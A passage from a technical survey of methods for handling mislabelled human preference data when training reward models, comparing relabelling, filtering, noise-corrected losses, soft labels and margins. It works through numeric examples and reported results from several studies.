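| one pass over 2,000 labels | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| four passes over 2,000 labels | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| one pass over 8,000 labels | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The gold model always gives the same answer about the same pair, so four votes per pair would have produced four identical labels. Training on them once is much the same as making four passes over one set. In this setting, four times as many judgments on the same pairs barely improved the loss, while four times as many pairs improved it more than five times as much. The experiment covers only the extreme case of perfect labels, in which repeated votes have no mistakes to correct.

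Coste and colleagues trained 44M proxy reward models on datasets of different sizes, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels flipped. They measured the gold reward after best-of-12,500 sampling and after 3,000 steps of PPO. More data also helped when the labels were noisy, following a trend similar to the one Gao and colleagues had found.

Neither study compared single labels with majority votes at an equal number of judgments, though the design of Coste and colleagues would allow it. Their 46,000 judgments could give single labels for 46,000 pairs, with 25% flipped, or majority votes of three for about 15,300 pairs, with 15.6% flipped. By the formula, these are equivalent to about 11,500 and 7,200 clean labels, so the single labels should give the better policy. A third run with 11,500 clean labels would test whether this fourfold reduction for single labels holds after optimization.

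Developers can also choose when to collect the labels. They can label everything at the start or spread the work over several rounds, each time training a new reward model on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to k rounds that each cover an equal part of the distance d:

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 4, one round gives a gold reward of 2.9 and four rounds give 4.0. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which is optimistic if the rounds share a fixed budget and each reward model is trained only on the labels from its own round. Adding rounds also does not change α in the formula, and Gao and colleagues attribute the effect of independent noise in the proxy to α. New rounds should therefore help more with errors on responses unlike the training data than with noise from randomly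 flipped labels.

### Fewer labels of higher quality

Dropping the least reliable labels raises average quality at no extra cost, but Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence labels generally didn't help. This may be because those labels still add more signal than noise. Suppose annotators are unsure about 30% of pairs and wrong on 10% of the others. By a rough calculation, dropping the unsure labels increases the effective sample size only if more than about 32% of them are wrong. The case for dropping them is weaker still because unsure labels tend to fall on close pairs, where mistakes do little harm.

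Paying for better annotators is easier to justify. A label from someone who errs 5% of the time is worth about 3.2 labels from someone who errs 25% of the time, so it is the better buy if it costs less than about 3.2 times as much. The advantage is larger if the cheaper annotators share a bias that the better ones lack.

HelpSteer2 is a small dataset built on this principle, with about 10,000 pairs and several annotators for each response. The reward model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on it did well on RewardBench, so a dataset of this size can be enough for good accuracy. The individual annotators may not have been unusually reliable, since Huang and colleagues scored them slightly below MultiPref's annotators. The dataset's quality may instead come from combining several ratings, or from the choice of prompts and responses. These results don't show whether a larger set of single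 ratings would have done better at the same cost.

### Sending selected pairs to people

A mixed strategy uses cheap labels for most pairs and reserves people for those that the cheap labeller probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, have a general-purpose language model label everything, then use a reward model's scores to choose pairs for human review. The method works in rounds:

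1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. For each training pair, the reward model's score for the rejected response is subtracted from its score for the chosen one. Sorting the pairs by this difference puts those on which the reward model agrees strongly with GPT-4o at the top, and those on which it disagrees at the bottom.
3. The pairs at the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees about as strongly as it agrees with the confident pairs at the top, have their labels reversed automatically. People label the pairs just above them.
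4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look reliable. A setting called the back-off ratio determines how many doubtful GPT-4o labels to leave out. It starts at 60% and falls to 10% as the data become cleaner.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the full dataset.

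They tested the method on HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training pairs, and on the Reddit summaries, with 93,000. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on random pairs helped little, unsurprisingly, since a random 6% of pairs contains only about 6% of GPT-4o's mistakes.

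Human labels helped much less without the repetition and the back-off. In a test that began with the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. The same amount of human labelling without the repetition and the back-off reached only 75.8%, because the remaining wrong labels outweighed the corrections.

Xu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy directly on each set of labels with Direct Preference Optimization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model on 4,000 test prompts.

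| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The sampling error on each win rate is about 0.8 points, so the lead over a fully human-labelled dataset is modest. Each row also gives only a single end point, so it can't show a peak or fall in win rate.

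The "human" labels are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues considered the original labels too noisy, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed the labels it disagreed with, 25% on HH-RLHF and 20% on the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments. If they reversed every such label, the simulated annotator's labels always match that reward model's ranking, with no random mistakes even on the hardest pairs. Real annotators err most on the pairs that RLTHF sends them, and the method repeats each of their labels four times. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong human labels would probably carry over into later rounds.

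The reversal raised the win rate of the policy trained on human labels from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. This suggests that the reversed labels were better on balance, but it doesn't show how RLTHF would perform with real people.

RLTHF can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favors longer answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and the affected pairs rise to the top of the ranking, where people check very few of them. Xu and colleagues ask people to review a sample from the top at the start, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs on HH-RLHF. That sample would expose a labeller who had misunderstood the task, but probably not one with a moderate bias.

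### Correcting many labels with a few clean ones

In CleanRM, Pan and colleagues instead use a small set of good labels to learn how often the rest are wrong, and then keep all the remaining labels. Each label applies to a single response. As introduced earlier, μ is the rate at which good responses are marked bad, and ν is the rate at which bad responses are marked good.

A small network first guesses μ and ν for every response with a noisy label. If the recorded label is r (1 for good and 0 for bad), the recovered label is

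(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With both rates at 25%, a "good" label becomes 1.5 and a "bad" label becomes −0.5. The average of these values over many labels is the true share of good responses.

The method then compares the recovered labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches one collection of points to another so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. The difference between two responses is small if their labels agree and a language model represents their texts similarly. The network adjusts its estimates of μ and ν to reduce the total difference, so that the recovered labels agree with clean labels on similar responses.

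Finally, the reward model trains with a corrected loss. For a label of "good", with ℓ(good) and ℓ(bad) as the ordinary losses for the two possible labels, it is

( (1 − ν)·ℓ(good) − μ·ℓ(bad) ) / (1 − μ − ν)

With a 25% flip rate in both directions, the corrected loss for a response labeled good is 1.5·ℓ(good) − 0.5·ℓ(bad). If a good response receives the right label 75% of the time, its average corrected loss is exactly ℓ(good). Pan and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the estimated rates are correct. The correction removes the average distortion from flipped labels but adds no information, so the random scatter remains and training still needs many labels.

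They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They converted each dataset's ratings into good or bad labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest, with flip rates that varied by response. The table gives R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for a model that does worse than always predicting the average.

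| Method | Clean labels used | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Of the 20 competing methods, SelectiveRM and TrainRef were the strongest in their groups. Most of the improvement over no correction can be achieved without clean labels, and CleanRM increases R² by 0.025 to 0.057 over SelectiveRM. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data.

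The comparison leaves out a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, and one trained with the extra noisy labels that the same money would have bought. Without these, a developer can't tell whether the clean labels were a good use of the budget. The correction also depends on how the clean labels were made, because if the same biased annotators produce both sets, their bias is treated as correct.

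Pan and colleagues also optimized policies against reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Starting from Qwen3-8B, the policy gave safe responses to 66.5% of the adversarial requests in HarmBench with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. CleanRM also did best on two other safety tests and with a Llama policy.

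These gains come from runs of 20 update steps, which Pan and colleagues chose to avoid overoptimization. The runs show that better labels can improve a policy early in training, but not whether they delay the peak in performance or reduce the decline after it. The judge, another language model, counts refusals as safe, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. A test of overoptimization would have to continue well past 20 steps and also measure helpfulness.

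## Finding and removing mislabelled pairs

RLTHF and CleanRM both rely on some trusted labels. Other methods flag possibly wrong labels using only the dataset and one or more models. The developer then decides whether to drop, flip, down-weight or recheck the flagged pairs.

### Ranking pairs with an ensemble

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, ranked the pairs in HH-RLHF by how strongly a group of reward models supported each label:

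1. They trained ten reward models, built on Llama 2 7B, on the same pairs in different random orders.
2. For each pair, they subtracted each model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one. The average of the ten differences is the pair's *preference strength*, and the standard deviation shows how much the models disagree.
3. They sorted the pairs from the lowest average to the highest.

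For a question about studying for a test, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's averaged −5.86 across ten reward models, with a standard deviation of 0.75. All ten models must have scored the rejected response higher, because none of ten numbers can lie more than three standard deviations from their average. The average difference was 0.003 for a question about a running routine, where both responses just asked what kind of running the user wanted. It was 9.16 for a request for a singer's home address, where annotators chose the refusal.

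About 25% of the training pairs had an average below zero, even though the models had trained on those labels. The standard deviation was lowest in the middle of the ranking and rose toward both ends, so a high standard deviation alone doesn't indicate a wrong label.

As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest strength.

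They also split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the rest did better than chance. Flipping the labels in the bottom two tenths improved validation performance.

This result is weaker evidence of labelling mistakes than it seems. Flipping a label at the bottom of the ranking replaces it with the ensemble's prediction, so a model trained on flipped labels learns to copy the ensemble. Its success shows that the ensemble's ranking generalizes to other pairs, as expected of any decent reward model. GPT-4's disagreement with the original labels of these pairs is more independent evidence of mistakes.

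The comparison also depends on the validation labels. On the original labels, the ordinary reward model outperformed the models trained on corrected labels until about step 4,500, and then declined. On GPT-4's labels, its performance fluctuated while the others stayed stable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model was overfitting to noise, but it may also have learned some consistent human preferences that GPT-4 doesn't share.

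### Confident learning

The ensemble evaluates the same labels it was trained on. *Confident learning*, the method behind the Cleanlab library, avoids this by splitting the data into several parts and predicting the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others.

It then sets each label's threshold to the average probability that the classifier gives that label among the examples that carry it. In its simplest form, the method flags an example if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold.

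When the two responses in each preference pair are in random order, the labels "first response better" and "second response better" have about the same threshold. If the classifier gives the recorded label an average probability of 70%, the method flags a pair when the classifier gives the opposite label at least 70%. A pair with predicted probabilities of 60% and 40% stays in the dataset whichever response the annotator chose.

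The threshold falls as the classifier gets worse, reaching about 50% if it can't predict the labels at all. That may be why Cleanlab flagged nearly half of SHP.

### Filtering with optimal transport

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduces SelectiveRM, a method that ignores suspicious labels while the reward model trains. Like CleanRM, it works with single responses labelled good or bad, but it needs no clean labels. It has four steps:

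1. An existing reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar responses have similar numbers.
2. The new reward model, a small network on top of these embeddings, predicts a score for every response in the batch.
3. The method computes the cost of matching each recorded label with each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two responses' embeddings plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
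4. A solver finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the batch, called the *quota*, and leaves the rest unmatched. The reward model then trains only on the matched labels.

Suppose a batch contains several nearly identical responses, all with a 90% predicted chance of being good. Matching a "good" label within this group adds about 0.1 to the solver's objective, while matching a "bad" label adds 2.3. The "bad" label would fit better with a group of poor responses, but if that group is at a squared distance of 4, the match adds 4.1. A solver that can leave out part of the batch will therefore leave out the "bad" label.

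SelectiveRM's quota worked best when it was close to the share of correct labels. The researchers set it using Cleanlab's noise estimate, so the method also depends on confident learning.

The table gives R² on clean test labels after the researchers flipped some of the training labels.

| Labels flipped | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.791 |
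| 10% | 0.341 | 0.470 | 0.783 |
| 15% | 0.321 | 0.464 | 0.779 |
| 20% | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |
| 10% of good, 20% of bad | 0.334 | 0.465 | 0.777 |
| 20% of good, 10% of bad | 0.317 | 0.462 | 0.782 |
| 20%, no filtering | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 5% to 20% lowered R² by less than 3% on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, but by 18% on HelpSteer. Results for other methods are reported only at 20%, so it is unclear whether filtering helps when few labels are wrong. There is also no result for training on clean labels, which would show how much of the damage remains.

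Leaving out high-cost matches contributed more than comparing embeddings did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² was 0.751 when only leaving out high-cost matches, 0.710 when only comparing embeddings, and 0.772 when doing both.

### Selecting by loss or by annotator

Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so examples with a high loss early in training are more likely to be mislabelled. Loss-based selection relies on this tendency. Co-Teaching, a method from general machine learning, trains two networks and lets each choose low-loss examples for the other. In the test with 20% of labels flipped, it reached an R² of 0.119 on HelpSteer, 0.416 on UltraFeedback and 0.671 on PKU-SafeRLHF, only slightly better than no filtering.

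The loss on a preference pair depends only on the score difference and rises as that difference falls. Ranking pairs by one model's loss is therefore equivalent to ranking them by that model's score difference. The method of Wang and colleagues adds averaging over ten models.

Another option is to screen annotators instead of pairs. In the earlier example of ten annotators, discarding the guesser's labels lowers the error rate from 9.5% to 5%. Flipping them would not help, since half would still be wrong.

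### Drop, flip, down-weight or recheck

The best treatment depends on how accurate the detector is. *Recall* is the share of wrong labels that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, and a detector has 70% recall and 60% precision. It flags 2,333 pairs, of which 1,400 have wrong labels and 933 have correct ones.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Equivalent clean labels |
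|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| drop | 7,667 | 600 | 7.8% | 5,500 |
| flip | 10,000 | 1,533 | 15.3% | 4,800 |
| recheck by an expert who errs 5% of the time | 10,000 | 717 | 7.2% | 7,300 |

The last column uses the effective sample size formula and assumes random errors. Dropping the flagged pairs loses 933 correct labels but is still better than flipping them, which corrects 1,400 labels and makes 933 correct ones wrong. With 70% recall, flipping is better when precision exceeds about 70%.

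A flagged label in this example is more likely wrong than right, so keeping its recorded direction does harm even at a reduced weight. The best option is to flip it and give it about a quarter of the weight of an unflagged label, but this adds the equivalent of only about 90 clean labels compared with dropping the flagged labels.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asked for only a single number between 1 and 14. The chosen response gave the right number, then added a long series of unrelated problems and answers. The method's confidence in this label, which it uses as a weight, was about 0.037. According to Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, RE-PO reweights both the recorded preference and its reverse, so a confidence this low almost fully flips the label.

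Rechecking gives the best dataset in the table but takes 2,333 expert judgments. The experts could add about as much information by labelling 2,333 new pairs instead.

#### Evidence on dropping and flipping

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with Direct Preference Optimization and scored its answers with a gold reward model that had no part in the cleaning. The table shows three of their detectors: an ensemble of eight reward models trained on the dataset being cleaned, a majority vote of six public reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge.

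| Detector | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| ensemble of eight | drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| ensemble of eight | flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| majority of six | drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| majority of six | flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o | drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
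| GPT-4o | flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Yeh and Li tested five detectors with both treatments on the four datasets, which gives 20 comparisons. Dropping led to the higher gold reward in 16 of them.

A pair can be unreliable even if its label isn't reversed. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions with no data attached. Flipping the label doesn't help when both answers are generic or made up.

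Label quality does not easily explain some of the scores. Yeh and Li also tried dropping only the pairs that all six reward models rejected. These are a subset of the pairs that a majority rejected, so one would expect a gold reward between those for no cleaning and the majority rule. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, gold reward fell to 3.27, compared with 6.32 for no cleaning and 8.48 for the majority rule. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence.

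The majority rule also worked less well with other policies. Across five base models, it raised gold reward with every model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of the ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 combined.

This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that flipping helped. They flipped only the pairs at the bottom of the ranking, where GPT-4's low agreement with the labels suggests that precision is high. For pairs scored closer to zero, GPT-4 agreed with about half the labels, so flipping them would introduce nearly as many errors as it fixed.

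#### Correcting labels during training

Cho and colleagues combine keeping the label, flipping it, and treating the pair as a tie while training a policy directly on the pairs. For each pair, they measure how much training has raised the policy's relative preference for the chosen response and compare this with recent pairs. They put most of the weight on keeping the label when the value is high, most on flipping it when the value is very low, and more on a tie when the value is near the average. Training starts with the ordinary loss, and later corrections are strongest where the weights clearly favor one option.

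With 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed, the method won 67%, 66%, 71% and 62% of comparisons with a policy trained on the original labels. The test had only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points and the differences between noise levels are probably chance. In a separate test without added label reversals, removing the method's option to flip labels lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%.

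The method is much less accurate as a detector than the one in the worked example. With 20% of labels corrupted, a reversed pair received a higher flip weight than an unreversed one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the weights can be rescaled so that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, catching 70% of the reversed pairs would mean flagging about 36% of the unreversed ones. Precision would be about 32%, and flipping every flagged pair would raise the number of wrong labels per 10,000 from 2,000 to 3,500. The true precision may be higher, since some of the unreversed labels were probably wrong to begin with. Even so, the low estimate helps explain why Cho and colleagues apply partial corrections and describe the weights as training signals rather than verdicts on individual labels.

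### Errors that detectors miss or create

A model that has memorized a wrong label will predict that label, so the pair moves up the ranking and looks reliable. Wang and colleagues limited this by training for a single pass, and confident learning avoids it by using held-out predictions. Cho and colleagues face a related problem, because the policy's early mistakes could determine which labels it flips later. Delaying corrections until 30% of training had passed barely changed how well they detected reversed pairs (73.4% against 73.1%), which suggests that early mistakes weren't the main limit.

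Public reward models aren't trained on the labels they are used to check, but their disagreement with a label doesn't prove it wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that, in most task categories of open preference datasets, an independent reward model preferred the rejected response in a non-negligible share of pairs. The researchers take this as support for filtering by reward, but in some of those pairs the annotator could be right and the reward model wrong. The gold model in Yeh and Li's tests may also share preferences with the six models used for filtering, which would bias the tests in favor of the filtered datasets.

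Filters also remove correct labels on difficult pairs. When Yeh and Li used the ensemble of eight to drop 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of UltraFeedback, gold reward fell from 4.11 with all the data to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73. Cleanlab had flagged only about 6% of that dataset's single-response labels, so most of the dropped pairs probably had correct labels. On HH-RLHF, which seems to be noisier, dropping 30% raised gold reward from 6.00 to 6.33.

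Minority preferences look like errors to a detector that learns what most annotators prefer. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, a confident detector could flag every minority label. HH-RLHF may have a similar problem because it combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. A label that favors a full answer may be right when judged for helpfulness but look wrong when judged for harmlessness.

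Systematic errors can make the detector flag correct labels and keep wrong ones. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 labels come from annotators who give length as much weight as quality, and 2,000 come from careful annotators who judge only quality. As in the earlier worked case, the first group gets 25% of its labels wrong, or 2,000. A reward model that follows the majority disagrees with the careful annotators on a quarter of their pairs, so the detector flags 500 labels, all of them correct. Dropping them raises the share of wrong labels from 20% to 21% (2,000 of 9,500). Flipping them raises it to 25% (2,500 of 10,000), and every label then follows the biased rule. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that their signal may be imperfect when the policy and the reference model it started from share systematic errors.

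### Effect on overoptimization

None of these studies shows that removing or correcting wrong labels narrows the proxy–gold gap, because none tracks both rewards through the same optimization run. Yeh and Li measure gold reward, but only for finished policies trained without a separate reward model. The SelectiveRM experiments optimized policies against its scores for only 20 steps, to avoid overoptimization. For a Qwen2.5 7B policy, the share of safe responses on HarmBench was 74.5% with filtering and 72.7% without it.

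Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether correcting labels reduces overoptimization. They ran PPO without a KL penalty against an ordinary reward model and against models trained with corrected or softened labels. Late in training, the policy's KL distance rose quickly and erratically with the ordinary reward model, but steadily with the others. The perplexity of its outputs followed a similar pattern. GPT-4 judged the final policies on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts and found a clear improvement on the harmful prompts and a smaller one on the ordinary prompts. The steadier runs suggest that the corrected reward models had fewer extreme errors for the policy to exploit, but without a gold reward we can't tell whether quality peaked later or fell less.

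The design of Coste and colleagues would allow a direct test. An experimenter could flip a known set of labels, clean the data with each detector, and optimize a policy against each resulting reward model. Because the flips are known, the experimenter could also measure each detector's precision and recall, which Yeh and Li couldn't do on real data.

Based on the earlier example with 1% unusual responses, the gold reward at 5.9 nats would be roughly 1.8 with 20% of labels flipped and 2.8 with clean labels. Dropping the pairs flagged by the detector from the worked example would raise the 1.8 to roughly 2.3, and reversing their labels instead would raise it to roughly 2.1.

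These figures depend on the detector working equally well on every kind of response. It probably works worst on unusual responses, where it has few labels to compare. Cleaning could then improve accuracy by correcting many ordinary pairs, but leave the errors that a policy is most likely to exploit.

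## Soft labels, margins and noise-corrected losses

Dropping or flipping suspect pairs will remove or reverse some correct labels. Another option is to keep every pair and change the loss. A *soft label* replaces "A is better" with a probability, which limits how far apart the reward model scores the two responses. A *margin* is a minimum score difference, usually larger for stronger preferences, and it pushes the scores apart. A *corrected loss* assumes a flip rate and undoes its average effect, which also pushes the scores apart.

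### One pair under each loss

Take the earlier pair in which the reward model scores response A two points above response B, and suppose the annotator chose A. The ordinary loss, written loss(A over B), is 0.13, and loss(B over A) is 2.13. The three remedies change the loss as follows:

soft label: t·loss(A over B) + (1 − t)·loss(B over A)

margin: −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) − m))) )

corrected: ( (1 − ε)·loss(A over B) − ε·loss(B over A) ) / (1 − 2ε)

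Here t is the target probability that A wins, m is the margin and ε is the assumed flip rate. *Label smoothing* gives every recorded winner the same target probability, such as 90%. A vote share sets t from the annotators' split, so a two-to-one vote for A gives t = 2/3.

In the table, the push is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens. A negative push narrows the gap.

| Loss | Value | Push | Gap at which the push stops |
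|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.13 | 0.12 | none |
| label smoothing, t = 90% | 0.33 | 0.02 | 2.20 |
| vote share, t = 2/3 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.69 |
| margin of 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | none |
| corrected, ε = 25% | −0.87 | 0.62 | none |

Label smoothing barely changes this pair's reward gap, because a gap of 2 is already close to the smoothed target. Training on the vote share would shrink the gap to about a third of its size. The other losses keep widening the gap as long as this is the pair's only label.

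### Soft labels

Label smoothing with a target of 90% gives the same loss, on average, as flipping 10% of the labels at random. Smoothing therefore adds to the shrinking effect of flipped labels instead of undoing it. With 15% of labels flipped, the largest reward gap a model can learn from many labels is 1.73, and smoothing at 10% lowers it to 1.27.

Smoothing keeps a model's errors smaller when it has memorized a wrong label, because widening the reward gap beyond 2.20 doesn't lower the loss. Unlike real label flips, smoothing also adds no random scatter.

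Wang and colleagues found label smoothing useful mainly on pairs with strong preferences. When they trained a reward model only on the 10% of HH-RLHF pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. Smoothing slowed the fall in training loss and improved the result. It had hardly any effect on pairs with almost no preference.

They also smoothed the labels of pairs with a negative preference strength and added margins to all pairs, and this combination produced one of the steady PPO runs described earlier. GPT-4 judged the policies. It agreed with human judges on 91% of comparisons, and the humans agreed with each other on 93%, but with 100 prompts of each kind the standard error is about 5 points.

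Smoothing every pair equally may do harm when labels are fairly clean. Cho and colleagues trained policies on UltraFeedback with either a smoothed loss or the ordinary loss, without adding any label flips. Across three base models and seven test sets, the smoothed policy won more than half of its comparisons with the ordinary one in only 3 of 21 cases.

#### Vote shares

Training on a vote share of 2/3 is the same as training separately on two votes for A and one for B, each weighted by a third, so it keeps the split that a majority vote discards. At a 25% flip rate, three votes with their split carry 0.45 bits of information about which response is better, compared with 0.37 for the majority label and 0.57 for three single labels on different pairs. Soft labels therefore make repeated votes more informative, but still less informative than labels on new pairs.

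After a 2–1 vote for A at this flip rate, the probability that A is better is 75%, while A's vote share is two-thirds. If that probability were used as the target instead, the Bradley–Terry formula would turn confidence into a score gap. For example, if ten annotators all agree that A is very slightly better, A should have a small lead, but a target close to 100% would give it a large one.

#### Weighting by reliability

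Huang and colleagues use annotator agreement to weight pairs instead of softening their labels. After estimating each annotator's reliability, they add up the reliability scores behind each response, leaving out ties, and convert them into shares P and 1 − P. The weight follows from the entropy of the split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one:

s = 1 − entropy(P)

weight = ½ · ( tanh(s/λ) + 1 )

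λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1, a 2–1 vote among equally reliable annotators gets a weight of 0.54 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. Since s is never negative, the weight is never below 0.5, so even a pair with evenly split votes has more than half the influence of a unanimous one. Before training, the method removes pairs it infers to be ties.

A weight changes the size of a pair's effect on the model, but not its direction. With a weight of 0.54, the 2–1 pair still pushes A's score up without limit, whereas a soft label of 2/3 stops pushing once the score gap reaches 0.69. Huang and colleagues apply the weights to Direct Preference Optimization and report better results than standard baselines.

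### Margins

The simplest margins come from graded labels. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a scheme tried for Llama 2 that sets the margin to 3, 2, 1 or 0 when the preferred response is rated "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better", respectively. A related method instead multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, which is like repeating pairs with stronger preferences in the data.

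Label flips shrink the reward gap a model learns between two responses, and margins widen it again. If annotators flip 25% of the labels on a pair with a deterministic correct answer, a reward model with unlimited labels learns a gap of 1.10. With a margin of 1 on every label the gap becomes 1.78, and with a margin of 2 it becomes 2.71. The wider gap contains no new information about the pair, but it strengthens the reward relative to a fixed KL penalty. A policy trained on that reward may therefore move further only because the scores are larger.

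#### Margins from an ensemble

Wang and colleagues set each pair's margin to its preference strength, the average score difference across their ten reward models. They print the margin outside the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since it would be a constant there and have no effect on training. With the margin inside the logarithm, the pair about a singer's home address, whose strength was 9.16, would still have a gradient of magnitude one half with respect to the gap when the gap reached 9.16.

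Using negative strengths unchanged in the margin would leave the labels on such pairs with little influence, without anyone having to drop or flip the pairs. The pair about studying for a test had a strength of −5.86, so its loss would be near zero unless the new model scored the chosen response at least several points below the rejected one.

Margins alone didn't make PPO more stable, though. The policy's KL distance rose as erratically with the margin-only reward model as with the ordinary one, but GPT-4 still preferred the margin-only policy to the ordinary one on harmful prompts. An ensemble's margins also reproduce its biases. If the ten models all favor long answers, the largest margins will go to pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer.

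#### Preferences over preferences

People find it hard to put a consistent number on how much better one response is than another, so Chittepu and colleagues ask labellers which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose a labeller says that A beats B by more than C beats D, and the model currently scores C one point above D. The loss for A and B then includes a margin of 1, as in the table above. They hold the C–D gap fixed during this update, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by scoring D above C. They also limit margins to between 0 and 10 and compute them from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

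They trained Llama 3.2 3B directly on UltraFeedback pairs, derived the strength comparisons from the dataset's scores, and used UltraRM, a larger reward model, as the judge. The table gives win rates against a policy trained without margins, and the accuracy of each policy's implied rewards on test pairs.

| Margin | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 71.2% |
| 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 71.2% |
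| score difference from the dataset | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| from preferences over preferences, drawn at random | 62.4% | 71.1% |
| from preferences over preferences, each pair used equally | 57.8% | 80.0% |

The policy with the highest accuracy did not give the best answers. Chittepu and colleagues explain that treating every pair equally improves the ranking of close pairs but worsens the ranking of clear ones.

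The 1-point lead over score differences is within the margin of error, but score differences require a rating of every response. Strength comparisons from GPT-4.1 mini on only 5,000 pairs gave a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for score differences. The judge, UltraRM, was trained on UltraFeedback, so it reflects the same preferences as the labels. It agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 69% of prompts.

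In the team's noise tests, uniform flips of the strength comparisons lowered the random version's win rate, while margin-dependent flips left it between 56% and 59%. Neither test changed the labels for which response was better, so the results show how margins perform under errors in strength but not under reversed preferences.

#### Learned thresholds

Margins of 3, 2 and 1 are arbitrary, so Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their *ordinal regression* places thresholds along the scale of score differences. Suppose the thresholds on the positive side are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones on the negative side. The probability that the gap s receives the label "better", the middle grade, is

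P(better) = 1/(1 + e^(−(3 − s))) − 1/(1 + e^(−(1.5 − s)))

At a gap of 2, the model gives "better" a probability of 35%, "significantly better" 27%, "slightly better" 20% and a tie 11%. The remaining 8% goes to labels that favor B. The loss for the label "better" is 1.04 at this gap and is lowest at a gap of 2.25, halfway between the two thresholds. Widening the gap further raises the loss, which doesn't happen with a margin. Training also has to penalize large thresholds, because a model that orders every training pair correctly could otherwise keep lowering the loss by multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor.

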